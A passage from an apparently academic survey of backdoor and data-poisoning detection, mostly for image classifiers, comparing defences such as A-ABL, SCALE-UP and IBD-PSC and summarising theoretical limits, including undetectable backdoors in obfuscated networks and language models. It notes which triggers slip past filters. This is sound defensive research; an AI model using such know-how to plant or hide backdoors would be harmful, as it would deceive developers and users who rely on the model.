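Khaddaj and colleagues find that every existing defence relies on an assumption that an attacker can violate. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in a network's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can make them blend in. Others assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Still others assume that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones, but clean-label poison can improve it.

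The robustness prior belongs on this list. Someone who trains at a radius of 8/255 assumes that no feature small enough to fit within that radius should determine the label. This assumption separates examples with a faint trigger and a false label from clean data, but it doesn't help detect the hats, which are far too large to fit within the radius and appear on correctly labelled cats. It can also penalise natural features. If a faint texture distinguishes two classes, clean examples that depend on it will have a high robust loss.

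Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a given feature, let g(k) be a model's average margin in favor of an example's label, taken over examples with that feature, when the training set contains exactly k other examples with it. The strength of the feature at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the gain from one more such example. A backdoor has to be strong at some k, since the model should fail on triggered examples when trained without poison and succeed when trained with it. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

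To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 and used them to estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the output on every other one. Poisoned examples should strongly support each other, so the method looks for the group with the greatest mutual support. An exact search is infeasible, so a local search starts from many random groups and scores each example by how often it ends up in the resulting groups.

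The experiments covered eight combinations of attack and poison rate, with dirty-label and clean-label poison. Before filtering, the models classified between 10.7% and 75.6% of triggered images correctly. Models retrained without the highest-scoring tenth of the data (a fifth in one case) classified between 83.1% and 85.1% correctly. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The method therefore works well for safe training but less well for flagging poisoned images, because at a poison rate of 1.5%, at most 750 of the 5,000 removed images can have been poisoned, a precision of at most 15%.

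One experiment also shows how the assumption can fail. Under a 5% dirty-label attack, each model trained on half of the dataset, which already contained so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference. The measured strength was therefore almost zero, and ranking examples by it put a random poisoned example above a random clean one only 61% of the time. This rose to 99% when each model trained on 30% of the data. But the experimenters diagnosed the problem by looking at examples they knew to be poisoned, and a defender doesn't know which examples those are.

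### Is detection possible in general?

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that detecting backdoors requires assumptions. Their detector receives the training set and the exact distribution of clean data, but no information about the attack. They prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and attack. If the number of possible examples is finite, a detector that works for every combination needs a training set of roughly the square root of that number. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of MNIST's size, so such a detector would need around 10⁹⁴⁴ training images.

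A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose all images are equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws poison from a random tenth of them. Each poisoned image looks like a clean one, so the only clue is that images repeat more often than they would in clean data. Detecting this requires a sample large enough to contain repeats, which means roughly the square root of the number of possible images.

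The theorem has an exception for poison that could never occur in clean data. Manoj and Blum's setting falls under this exception, because a stop sign labelled "speed limit" has probability zero when every label is correct. A detector that knew the clean distribution would therefore detect it. In practice, defenders don't know the distribution, but they can fill in part of it with the robustness prior, which is the assumption that close neighbours of a stop sign are also stop signs.

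*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves a related result for controlling physical systems from recorded data. A poisoned record can be identical to an honest one, so any detector that accepts the honest record must also accept the poisoned one. This is true even if the attacker can alter only a few data channels.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and Gallagher, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that any attack that works can be detected. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Pichler and colleagues do not require the poison to have any effect on the model, and the repeated images in the example above might well be harmless. Esfandiari and colleagues reason from the effect that a successful attack must have, which is also an assumption, closer to the strongest-feature assumption than to the robustness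 prior.

### Computational limits

Even when the information needed for detection is available, finding it may take too long. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker changes a function's output at a randomly chosen trigger and on very few other inputs. The defender sees a function and an input and has to decide whether the input is the trigger. With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if the share of changed inputs is small compared with one divided by the VC dimension. The defender relearns the function many times from small random samples, has the relearned functions vote on the output at the given input, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the original function's output. The split-half filter relies on the same kind of disagreement.

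When computing time is limited, this defence still works for efficiently learnable classes of functions. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because the attacker can scramble the circuit so that the change is unrecognisable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses a similarly strict definition of hiding, in which no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from an honest one even with full access to the weights. In both cases the attacker supplies the finished model, so neither result shows that someone who can only poison the data could hide a backdoor this well.

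Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that every learning task has at least one of three things: a defence against manipulated inputs, a backdoor that its owner can use as a watermark, or an attack that looks like normal data and fools every defender with comparable resources. Tasks with bounded VC dimension always have a defence, and may also have a watermark. The defender is allowed to refuse suspicious inputs, but does not search the training set.

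*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) assumes that the rule deciding which inputs are triggers enters training only through the labels. A training run that installs the backdoor has then learned the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the run and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, attack success and the defender's recovery of the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it came from a hard cryptographic problem.

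This rules out one kind of perfect hiding, but not for attackers who also optimise the poisoned inputs, as many clean-label attacks do. Kaneko also treats recovering the rule as separate from detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs inputs already marked as triggered or not, which someone searching a dataset for poison does not yet have.

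## Experiments in which poisoned examples keep a high loss

Manoj and Blum tested adversarial training on a poisoned version of MNIST's 60,000 training digits. They took digits from nine of the ten classes, drew a faint X in the top left corner, labelled them as the tenth class and added them to the training set. The X changed no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then adversarially trained a small network with two convolutional layers, using a perturbation radius of 0.3, so each poisoned digit lay within the perturbation set of the digit it came from. The defender had to know the most the trigger could change any pixel but not the trigger's shape, because the perturbation set contained every change of up to 0.3 per pixel.

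The search for the worst version of each digit took 40 steps of size 0.01, with ten restarts. Training lasted only two epochs, or passes through the data. The table gives the results for target class 0. The robust loss here is the share of training examples the network misclassified under attack, and the training error is the share it misclassified without one.

| Poison rate | Robust loss on training data | Training error | Attack success rate | Attack success rate after ordinary training |
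|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 15% | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The other nine target classes gave nearly the same results, with an attack success rate of at most 0.06. After ordinary training, the training error was 0.01 at every poison rate, so the network had fitted the poison. Its robust loss was 1.00 even without poison, because adversarial perturbations could change its answer on practically every digit. A defender therefore can't use the robust loss of an ordinary network to detect poison and has to train a robust one.

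### How much of the error comes from poison

The published training errors do not separate poisoned digits from clean ones, but a simple calculation gives a good idea of the split. If the robust network misclassifies every poisoned digit and 2% of the clean ones (its error rate on the unpoisoned dataset), its training error at a poison rate of α should be α + 0.02(1 − α). This formula predicts 0.07, 0.17, 0.22 and 0.31 for the four poisoned datasets, and the measured values were 0.07, 0.17, 0.22 and 0.33.

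In the 30% run, the trigger worked on 5% of test digits and the network misclassified 6% of clean test digits, which explains the small gap. These rates give 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.06 × 0.70 ≈ 0.33.

The same calculation for the robust loss, starting from 0.09 on clean digits, gives predictions of 0.14, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.36. The first three are within 0.02 of the measurements, which is about the sampling error, since Manoj and Blum estimated the robust loss on 5,000 random training examples. At 30% poison, the measured loss was 0.41, higher than predicted. The robust loss on clean test digits also rose from 0.09 to 0.19, so this much poison made the network less robust in general.

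The network therefore fitted almost none of the poison, whereas the robust network of Sanyal and colleagues fitted most of the random labels on MNIST at the same radius. The difference may be due to the greater distance between conflicting digits in their experiment and to training time, since two epochs give a network little time to memorise individual digits. The MNIST trial does not show whether the poison would have kept its high loss in a longer run.

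### Precision at different poison rates

A defender could flag every training example that the robust network misclassifies. In the MNIST trial, recall would be close to 100%. If the network misclassifies all the poison and a share f of the clean examples, the precision is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + f(1-\alpha)}.$$

With f = 0.02 and a poison rate of 5%, the 60,000 clean digits produce about 1,200 false alarms and there are about 3,160 poisoned digits, so the precision is about 72%. At a poison rate of 0.1%, there are still about 1,200 false alarms but only 60 poisoned digits, so the precision is about 5%.

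These are estimates from the published totals, since Manoj and Blum did not measure precision. The error rate of 0.02 is rounded and could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, so the precision could be between 68% and 78% at a 5% poison rate, and between 4% and 6% at 0.1%. The estimate for 0.1% also assumes that the network would still misclassify poison much rarer than any in the trial. This seems plausible, because rarer poison has less effect on training.

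Even a precision of 5% would be useful to someone willing to inspect the flagged examples. They would look at about 1,260 digits instead of 60,060, and might notice the same X on 60 of them. Removing the flagged examples automatically would also discard 2% of the clean data, which would be wasteful but tolerable on MNIST.

Flagging every digit that the network misclassifies under attack would work less well here. It would flag 9% of the clean digits, so precision would be about 37% at a 5% poison rate and 1% at 0.1%. The network already misclassifies the poisoned digits without an attack, so the attack adds only false alarms. The attack would help with triggers between one and two radii long, whose labels a network can fit without the required margin.

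### Blend and WaNet on photographs

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) followed the loss of poisoned images through a much longer run in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with false labels and either the Blend overlay, at an opacity of 0.1, or WaNet's warping. They first removed images that were unusually hard to perturb, which eliminated at most about a tenth of the poisoned images for either trigger. They then trained a network on the rest for 100 epochs at a radius of 8/255.

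On the Blend dataset, the loss on clean images fell during training, with and without perturbation, while the loss on poisoned images stayed high. Histograms for the finished models show high losses on poisoned images for both Blend and WaNet.

The removal step does not explain this. After ordinary training on the same reduced datasets, the attack success rate was 99.95% for Blend and 98.6% for WaNet. Adversarial training on the full datasets reduced it to 3.4% and 3.6%. The histograms also show high losses on BadNets and Trojan poison, but that is weaker evidence because the removal step had taken nearly all of those images out of the training set, and a model would not be expected to fit false labels it was not trained on.

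The twice-the-radius rule does not fully explain the results either. At an opacity of 0.1, Blend can change a pixel value by up to 25.5/255, well above the limit of 16/255. Warping can change pixels along sharp edges by even more. A robust fit may therefore exist for many of these images, but training did not find it. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute the results to the perturbations, which they say break the connection between the trigger and the target class. A change of 8/255 in every pixel can probably cancel much of a faint overlay while leaving the picture recognisable, which makes the trigger an unreliable clue during training. As the radius increased, the attack success rates began to fall at 2/255, and the backdoors were largely gone at 8/255.

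Zhao and Wressnegger took the high loss as a sign that the final model was safe and did not use it to flag poisoned images. Flagging them would be harder than on MNIST because the robust network also does badly on many clean photographs. The model trained on the reduced Blend dataset misclassified about 17% of clean test images without an attack and about 52% under attack. Its error on clean training images was probably lower, but the histograms show that many of these images also had a high loss under perturbation.

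### Clean images that look like poison

The number of false alarms grows quickly with the radius. The robust network that Sanyal and colleagues trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 1 misclassified about 7,000 of the 50,000 training images, compared with about 1,400 at a radius of 0.25. If 500 of the images were poisoned and the robust network misclassified all of them, flagging every misclassified image would have a precision of about 27% at a radius of 0.25 and 7% at a radius of 1.

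Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, explain the growth with a linear classifier. They prove that perturbations widen the difference in difficulty between examples near the decision boundary and those far from it. They measure difficulty by the size of the loss gradient, but the loss follows the same pattern. If a perturbation can move any example one unit towards the boundary, the cross-entropy loss of an example one unit away rises from 0.31 to 0.69. For an example five units away, it rises only from 0.007 to 0.018. Clean images that were slightly difficult for an ordinary network can therefore have a very high robust loss.

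Some of these images have wrong labels that no attacker put there. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 by hand, and their robust networks failed to fit these images, while ordinary networks fitted them. Such images count as false alarms in a search for poison, but removing them is usually welcome.

Other high-loss images are correctly labelled but rare. Sanyal and colleagues measured rarity by self-influence, which is how much an image's presence in the training set raises the chance that a model classifies that image correctly. Self-influence is high when the model can't learn the same thing from any other training image. It was higher than average among the CIFAR-10 images that only the robust network misclassified. If these images are removed, a model can't learn to recognise similar rare images in the test set.

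Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* when they ranked the whole training set by each image's average loss under attack over all epochs. The easiest images of each class looked much alike. The hardest were far more varied, and some were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

Lee and colleagues tested directly whether a robust network can learn such images from the rest of the data. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest images. Under attack, the first network classified up to 100% of those 5,000 images correctly and the second 0%. By contrast, a network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still classified many of them correctly. The network could fit a hard image's label only by memorising it, as with a false label. They also gave the 5,000 hardest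 images random labels, and the network's robust accuracy on test images hardly changed.

Training several robust models and averaging their losses would remove few of these false alarms. Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points and compared how they ranked the training images by loss under attack. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.85, so the networks put about 92% of image pairs in the same order. Networks with different architectures also gave similar rankings, which suggests that the difficulty is largely a property of the images.

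How much the false alarms matter depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10,000 images, a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy on clean test images fell from 87.2% to 84.7%, while accuracy under attack rose from 51.8% to 53.4%. A defender who only wants a safe model may accept the lower clean accuracy, but one who wants to trace the poison to a supplier would have a list of mostly unpoisoned images.

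Recent work also uses rankings of this kind to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) describes a method that perturbs only examples close to the decision boundary or with large gradients. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes one that perturbs only the least stable 20–30% of each batch, which gave higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than perturbing every image. Both methods treat unstable examples as especially useful for training, so a defender who used the same rankings to delete suspected poison could remove valuable clean images.

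### When to measure the loss

False alarms become fewer as training continues. Liu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into ten groups by difficulty and found that loss fell fastest for the easiest group at first and for the harder groups late in training. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports on two robust networks trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Both networks classified nearly all the atypical training images correctly. Under attack, the smaller network still classified about 80% of them correctly and the larger about 100%.

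Long training helps detection only if the poison keeps its high loss while the network memorises the hard clean images. In Zhao and Wressnegger's run, the Blend poison kept a high loss for 100 epochs, even after they lowered the learning rate. Lee and colleagues saw networks begin to memorise hard images after such a drop. Other false labels may not keep a high loss for as long. When Dong and colleagues gave random labels to a growing share of CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy widened steadily until training no longer converged. The widening gap suggests that the networks memorised many of the wrong labels. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell in advance how long the poison will keep a high loss.

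Averaging the loss over all epochs, as Liu and colleagues do, reduces this problem because an image that the network memorises late still has a high average. They report that neither the architecture nor the length of training changes the ranking much. But hard clean images also keep their high rank, so the defender's list is more stable but has the same kind of false alarms.

Ordinary training may help to separate poisoned images from hard clean ones, because models learn many backdoors easily but tend to learn hard clean images slowly. In the experiments in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the average loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones for all nine attacks, and was almost zero after two epochs for six of them. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) shows that some correctly labelled images have losses as high as those of mislabelled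 ones early in ordinary training.

A Blend image should therefore be easy for an ordinary network to fit but hard for a robust one, while many hard clean images should be hard for both. This comparison is inferred from separate experiments, and it may fail when poison is rare. Zhao and Wressnegger found that ordinary training fitted BadNets poison faster than clean images at a poison rate of 10%, but not at 1%.

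### Setting an alarm for a whole dataset

The algorithm in Theorem 14 rejects a dataset when its robust loss is too high, which in practice requires knowing what loss is normal. Across the ten target classes in the MNIST trial, the robust loss was between 0.07 and 0.09 without poison and between 0.12 and 0.14 at a 5% poison rate. A threshold of 0.10 would have separated the clean runs from the poisoned ones. But each percentage point of poison adds only about 0.009 to the loss, so the increase at a 1% poison rate would be smaller than the differences between clean runs.

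The same threshold would be useless on other data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang and colleagues, robust training error on clean data was about 6.5%, while Dong and colleagues trained a larger network until it was close to zero. A network trained for less time can have a much higher error on the same images. The reference value must therefore be measured on trusted data, with the same network, radius and training schedule. The trusted data also need a similar share of rare and ambiguous images, or unusual photographs from an honest supplier could be wrongly flagged.

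Measuring robustness only on trusted test images would not be enough to detect the poison. After adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10, Zhao and Wressnegger's network classified 45.3% of clean test images correctly under attack. After training on each of seven poisoned versions of the dataset, the figure was between 46.2% and 47.3%, so the poison caused no visible drop.

Comparing training data with trusted test data works better on MNIST. At a poison rate of 5%, the robust loss was 0.13 on the training set and 0.09 on clean test digits, whereas without poison it was 0.09 on both. But the comparison works only if the network does about equally well on clean examples whether or not it has trained on them. On CIFAR-10, a poison rate of 5% might raise the training error of Yang and colleagues' network to about 11%, still far below its 56.5% error on clean test images under attack. A fairer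 comparison would use suspect images that the network has not trained on, as the split-half filter does. If a network misclassifies 17% of new clean images and all new poisoned ones, a batch with 5% poison would have an error rate of about 21%, and a few thousand images would be enough to detect the difference.

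## Experiments in which poisoned examples resist perturbation

Poisoned examples can also stand out by having an unusually low loss. After ordinary training, a tiny adversarial perturbation changes a network's prediction on most clean images, but often fails to do so on images with a conspicuous patch. The first half of Zhao and Wressnegger's defence, A-ABL, uses this difference to remove the images that are hardest to perturb. The second half is the long adversarial training run in which Blend and WaNet poison kept a high loss.

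The two signals are compatible because they come from different networks and different triggers. The high loss appears in a robust network that fails to fit the false labels. The first half of A-ABL tests how easily the answers of an ordinary network change after it has fitted those labels. The trigger must also be much larger than the perturbation for poisoned examples to resist it. In Manoj and Blum's MNIST trial, the trigger and the perturbation were the same size, so the poisoned digits did not resist. A-ABL's test allows a change of only 2/255, far less than a patch makes.

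### Loud and faint triggers

Zhao and Wressnegger trained ordinary networks on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and attacked the poisoned images at radii of up to 4/255. The networks still assigned BadNets and Trojan images to the target class, and extra attack steps made no difference. Blend and WaNet images were easy to perturb, much like clean ones.

A rough calculation suggests why, assuming that each pixel adds to the target class's score in proportion to how far the trigger changed it. If a patch changes pixel values by 255/255, a perturbation of 2/255 can remove less than 1% of its effect. The Blend overlay, at the opacity of 0.1 used here, changes them by at most 25.5/255, so the same perturbation can remove about 8% of its effect, and more where the overlay is fainter. The perturbation also acts on the rest of the picture, which is how it changes the answers on clean images. But once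 a network has learned a strong patch, the patch outweighs the contents of almost any picture, which leaves a wide margin in favour of the target class.

The loud triggers in these experiments are BadNets, Trojan, CLB and IAB, and the faint ones are Blend, WaNet and SSBA. IAB uses a different pattern for each image, so a trigger can resist perturbation without being the same in every image. The patch triggers also produced stronger backdoors. At a poison rate of 1%, BadNets and Trojan still had an attack success rate of 100%, while Blend and WaNet had lower rates.

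Resistance to perturbation can reveal rare poison that the ordinary loss does not. With BadNets at a poison rate of 1%, the speed of ordinary training did not distinguish poisoned images from clean ones, but under attack the poisoned images had a low loss and the clean images had a high loss.

### The A-ABL procedure

The defender needs no trusted data and no estimate of the poison rate. On CIFAR-10 the procedure runs as follows.

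1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the whole dataset for 20 epochs.
2. Attack every training image in five steps at a radius of 2/255. The search resembles projected gradient descent without the random starting point.
3. Compute the symmetric cross-entropy loss of each perturbed image, using the label it has in the dataset.
4. Choose a threshold with Otsu's method and remove every image whose loss is below it.
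5. Discard the network and adversarially train a new one on the remaining images for 100 epochs, at a radius of 8/255 with ten attack steps.

Symmetric cross-entropy makes the two groups in step 4 easier to separate. If p is the probability that the network gives to an image's label, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SCE}} = -a\ln p + b\,C\,(1-p).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and the second is reverse cross-entropy. A later paper, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025), gives the default values for CIFAR-10 as a = 0.1, b = 1 and C = −ln 10⁻⁵, or about 11.5. An image that resists the attack with p = 0.99 then has a loss of 0.12. Two images that the attack changes completely, with p = 0.001 and p = 0.000001, have losses of 12.2 and 12.9. Ordinary cross-entropy would give these two 6.9 and 13.8, spreading the changed images over a wide range instead of keeping them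 in a compact group.

Otsu's method was designed to separate light pixels from dark ones. It tries every threshold and picks the one that maximises w₀w₁(μ₀ − μ₁)², where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of images on each side and μ₀ and μ₁ are their mean losses. The threshold therefore adapts to the data, whereas some earlier defences set aside a fixed 10% or 50% of the images. But the method returns a threshold even when the dataset contains no poison.

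### What the removal step catches

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 10%, or 5% for CLB, which can poison only images from the target class. Recall and precision were calculated from the published sizes and poison rates of the datasets left after filtering. The last column shows the attack success rate after ordinary training on those datasets.

| Trigger | Images removed | Poison rate afterwards | Recall | Precision | Attack success rate |
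|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.7% | 0.13% | 98.9% | 56% | 4.53% |
| Trojan | 23.0% | 0.06% | 99.5% | 43% | 1.56% |
| CLB | 15.2% | 0.00% | 100% | 33% | 0.63% |
| IAB | 17.2% | 0.32% | 97.4% | 57% | 99.93% |
| Blend | 10.0% | 10.04% | 9.6% | 10% | 99.95% |
| SSBA | 10.0% | 10.49% | 5.6% | 6% | 100.00% |
| WaNet | 13.7% | 11.52% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 98.60% |

With BadNets, for example, the method removed 8,830 of the 50,000 images, including about 4,946 of the 5,000 poisoned ones. It also removed nearly all of the CLB poison, even though those images are correctly labeled, because the patch still makes them hard to perturb.

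The removal step does not work for faint triggers. For Blend, its precision of 10% is no better than that of removing images at random. For WaNet, the result is much worse than chance, because nearly all the removed images were clean, which raised the poison rate. Removing the images that are easy to perturb instead would not help much, since they make up 86% of the dataset and only 11.5% of them are poisoned.

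High recall does not guarantee a safe model. The removal step missed about 130 IAB images, which were enough for an attack success rate of 99.93% after ordinary training. With BadNets it missed about 54, and the backdoor mostly failed. Other factors besides the number of missed images matter too. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, about 145 IAB images remained, but the attack success rate was 1.93%.

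Zhao and Wressnegger also tried replacing the attack in step 2 with strong random image changes, such as developers use to vary training data. With RandAugment, only 18% of the BadNets dataset remained after the split, and 6.2% of those images were poisoned. The adversarial perturbation left 82% of the dataset, almost none of it poisoned, probably because it changes the model's answer on nearly any clean image without disturbing the patch.

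### Easy images as false alarms

The method removed 10.00% of the images from unpoisoned CIFAR-10, all of them false alarms. It removed the same share under the Blend and SSBA attacks and from unpoisoned Tiny-ImageNet, which suggests that the program always removes at least 10% of the images. If so, precision could never exceed 10% at a poison rate of 1%.

On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, the method discarded 50.6% of the unpoisoned dataset and 44.2% of the dataset containing BadNets poison, so the number of resistant images can't be used to tell whether a dataset is poisoned. The discarded images included all the BadNets poison, but only about 23% of them were poisoned. Traffic signs are probably just harder to perturb than the photographs in CIFAR-10. After adversarial training on clean data, a network classified 62% of test signs correctly under attack, compared with 45%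 of CIFAR-10 images.

These false alarms differ from the rare or ambiguous images that have a high robust loss. They resist perturbation and tend to be far from the decision boundary, and Zhao and Wressnegger argue that a network learns less from them. Networks trained in the ordinary way on the remaining CIFAR-10 images classified between 93.2% and 93.9% of clean test images correctly. In Zhao and Wressnegger's later experiments, networks trained on entire poisoned datasets scored between 93.4% and 94.3%. Removing thousands of clean images therefore had little effect on accuracy, although the list of removed images would still be a poor basis for accusing a supplier.

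### Results after adversarial training

The adversarial training in step 5 deals with the faint triggers. The next table compares the average results of A-ABL and four other defences that need no trusted data, across the seven attacks on CIFAR-10. ABL, the method from *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, isolates images that have a low loss early in training and then makes the network unlearn them. DBD and D-ST split the dataset and treat one part as clean. CBD suppresses the backdoor during training.

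| Defence | Clean accuracy | Average attack success rate | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 88.49% | 11.23% | 55.81% (WaNet) |
| DBD | 90.09% | 61.09% | 99.99% (Trojan) |
| D-ST | 91.43% | 25.42% | 99.72% (WaNet) |
| CBD | 90.09% | 16.41% | 69.10% (IAB) |
| A-ABL | 82.90% | 3.00% | 6.88% (IAB) |

Of the five, only A-ABL worked against every trigger. Its clean accuracy is six to nine points lower, almost entirely because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which was 83.47% even on unpoisoned data. But the network classified 47% of test images correctly under attack. Whether this robustness justifies the lower clean accuracy depends on whether the developer needs a robust model anyway. On Tiny-ImageNet, CBD came close to A-ABL's attack success rate (2.87% against 1.83%) with a clean accuracy almost nine points higher.

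The removal step and adversarial training are both necessary, since adversarial training alone left attack success rates close to 100% for loud triggers. For faint triggers, the removal step hardly matters. When Zhao and Wressnegger instead split the data with D-ST and left out only the images it classed as poisoned, 7.8% of the remaining images in one dataset were Blend poison, and 9.0% in the other were WaNet poison. Adversarial training still reduced the attack success rates to 6.0% and 3.7%, respectively. An attacker might look for a trigger that is faint enough to pass the removal step but loud enough to survive adversarial training.

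The defence also worked at poison rates of 1% and 5%, where no attack succeeded on more than 6% of test images. It was weaker against WaNet at 20%, where the attack succeeded on 14.28% of test images and clean accuracy was 72.17%. For every poisoned image, WaNet adds two correctly labelled, randomly distorted images to make the attack harder to notice. So at a poison rate of 20%, the attacker has altered 60% of the training set, much more than most attackers could manage.

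A-ABL produces a safe model, but its list of poisoned images includes only those with strong triggers. To list those with weak triggers too, a defender would have to flag every image with a high loss after step 5, which would also flag clean images that are hard to classify.

### Perturbing one part of the image

Whether a trigger resists perturbation also depends on the kind of perturbation. In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) replace a randomly placed patch of the image with an adversarial pattern of limited strength and measure how much the network's predicted probabilities change. On CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 5%, the predictions hardly changed for most poisoned images under both BadNets and Blend.

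This result differs from A-ABL's result for Blend, but the experiments also differed in two ways. The overlay had an opacity of 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the perturbation was confined to one patch, which left the rest of the overlay intact. Either difference could explain why the poisoned examples resisted perturbation.

Many clean images also resisted perturbation, so Pu and colleagues do not flag the resistant images directly. They treat the images whose predictions change the most as clean and make the network unlearn them while it continues to train on the rest. Over several rounds, the network gets worse at ordinary classification but keeps the backdoor. After the last round, the defender flags every image that the network still assigns its dataset label, and trains a new network on the others.

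Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 74.45% to 0.33%, with WaNet's rate falling to 0.00%. Average clean accuracy fell from 85.81% to 84.29%, similar to the drop from 87.86% to 86.04% on unpoisoned data. These figures show that the final models were safe, but not how many clean images the method flagged.

Pu and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why poisoned examples resist perturbation. It replaces the neural network with kernel regression, a simpler model, and applies as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones. A dataset with 5% poison is far from that limit, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

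### Brightening the image or scaling the network

Other detectors test resistance with large changes that need no adversarial search. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping them at the maximum. Its score, scaled prediction consistency, is the share of these brightened images that keep the original predicted label. Clean images tend to lose their label as they get brighter, while triggered ones tend to keep it.

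Guo and colleagues designed the test for screening inputs to a finished model. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a random triggered image scores higher than a random clean one, for which chance is 0.5. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC was 0.97 for BadNets, 0.95 for CLB and 0.92 for WaNet. It fell to 0.47 against a BadNets model that they had also trained to give brightened triggered images their true labels.

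The test works less well for finding poison in a training set. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.83 for BadNets, 0.73 for WaNet and 0.50 for Blend on CIFAR-10. It also reports that brightening can destroy the trigger. Once most pixels reach the maximum, a white patch disappears into a white background. In one example, the Blend overlay had practically vanished at a brightening factor of 7. Some clean images also keep their label, because dark objects remain visible when everything around them turns white.

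Their improved version darkens each image slightly and then applies a mask that keeps only the pixels the backdoor depends on. The defender doesn't know these pixels, so the algorithm alternates between finding a small mask under which the suspected images keep their predictions when brightened and using this mask to update the list of suspects. The method flags an image if more than half of its masked and brightened versions keep the original label, so the defender doesn't have to choose a threshold.

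At a poison rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, this method found 100% of BadNets poison, 99.9% of Blend poison and 88% of WaNet poison. It wrongly flagged 10% to 16% of clean images, so precision was about 42% for BadNets and 52% for Blend. On Tiny-ImageNet it flagged only 0.6% of clean images, and precision for BadNets was about 95%. Rare poison is again difficult. With a variant of Blend at a poison rate of 0.3%, recall was 90%, but wrongly flagging 12% of clean images would reduce precision to about 2%.

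Pal and colleagues then retrained models without the flagged images. The attack success rate fell to 0.52% for BadNets on CIFAR-10, but for WaNet it averaged 33% and varied widely between runs. In a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the method found 93.5% of the Blend-poisoned images, but the backdoor still worked on 89% of triggered images. As with IAB in the A-ABL experiments, the few poisoned images that remained were enough to implant the backdoor.

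*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) scales the network's weights instead of the image's pixel values, because pixel values have a maximum and weights do not. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which bring the signals between layers to a standard range, multiply them by one learned number and add another. IBD-PSC multiplies both learned numbers by 1.5, starting with the last layer and working backwards until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of trusted images. It builds five scaled networks this way and averages the probability they give to the label that the original network predicted for an image. It flags the image if the average is above 0.9.

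On CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC had an AUROC of 0.998 for Blend and 0.984 for WaNet. In the same tests, SCALE-UP scored 0.644 for Blend and 0.672 for WaNet, for which Guo and colleagues had reported 0.92. Hou and colleagues also applied IBD-PSC to poisoned training sets with three kinds of trigger. It found all the poison with almost no false alarms, and retrained models had attack success rates below 0.5%. Unlike A-ABL, IBD-PSC requires trusted images, although 100 were enough.

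IBD-PSC can still mistake clean images from the target class for poisoned ones. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that enough scaling makes a backdoored network assign every input to the target class. A clean image from that class would then keep its label, just like a poisoned one. In practice, the scaled networks often assigned such images to another class, which the researchers had not expected. Under WaNet, however, IBD-PSC wrongly flagged 69% of clean target-class images and 8% of other clean images, compared with 0.2% and 1.9% under BadNets.

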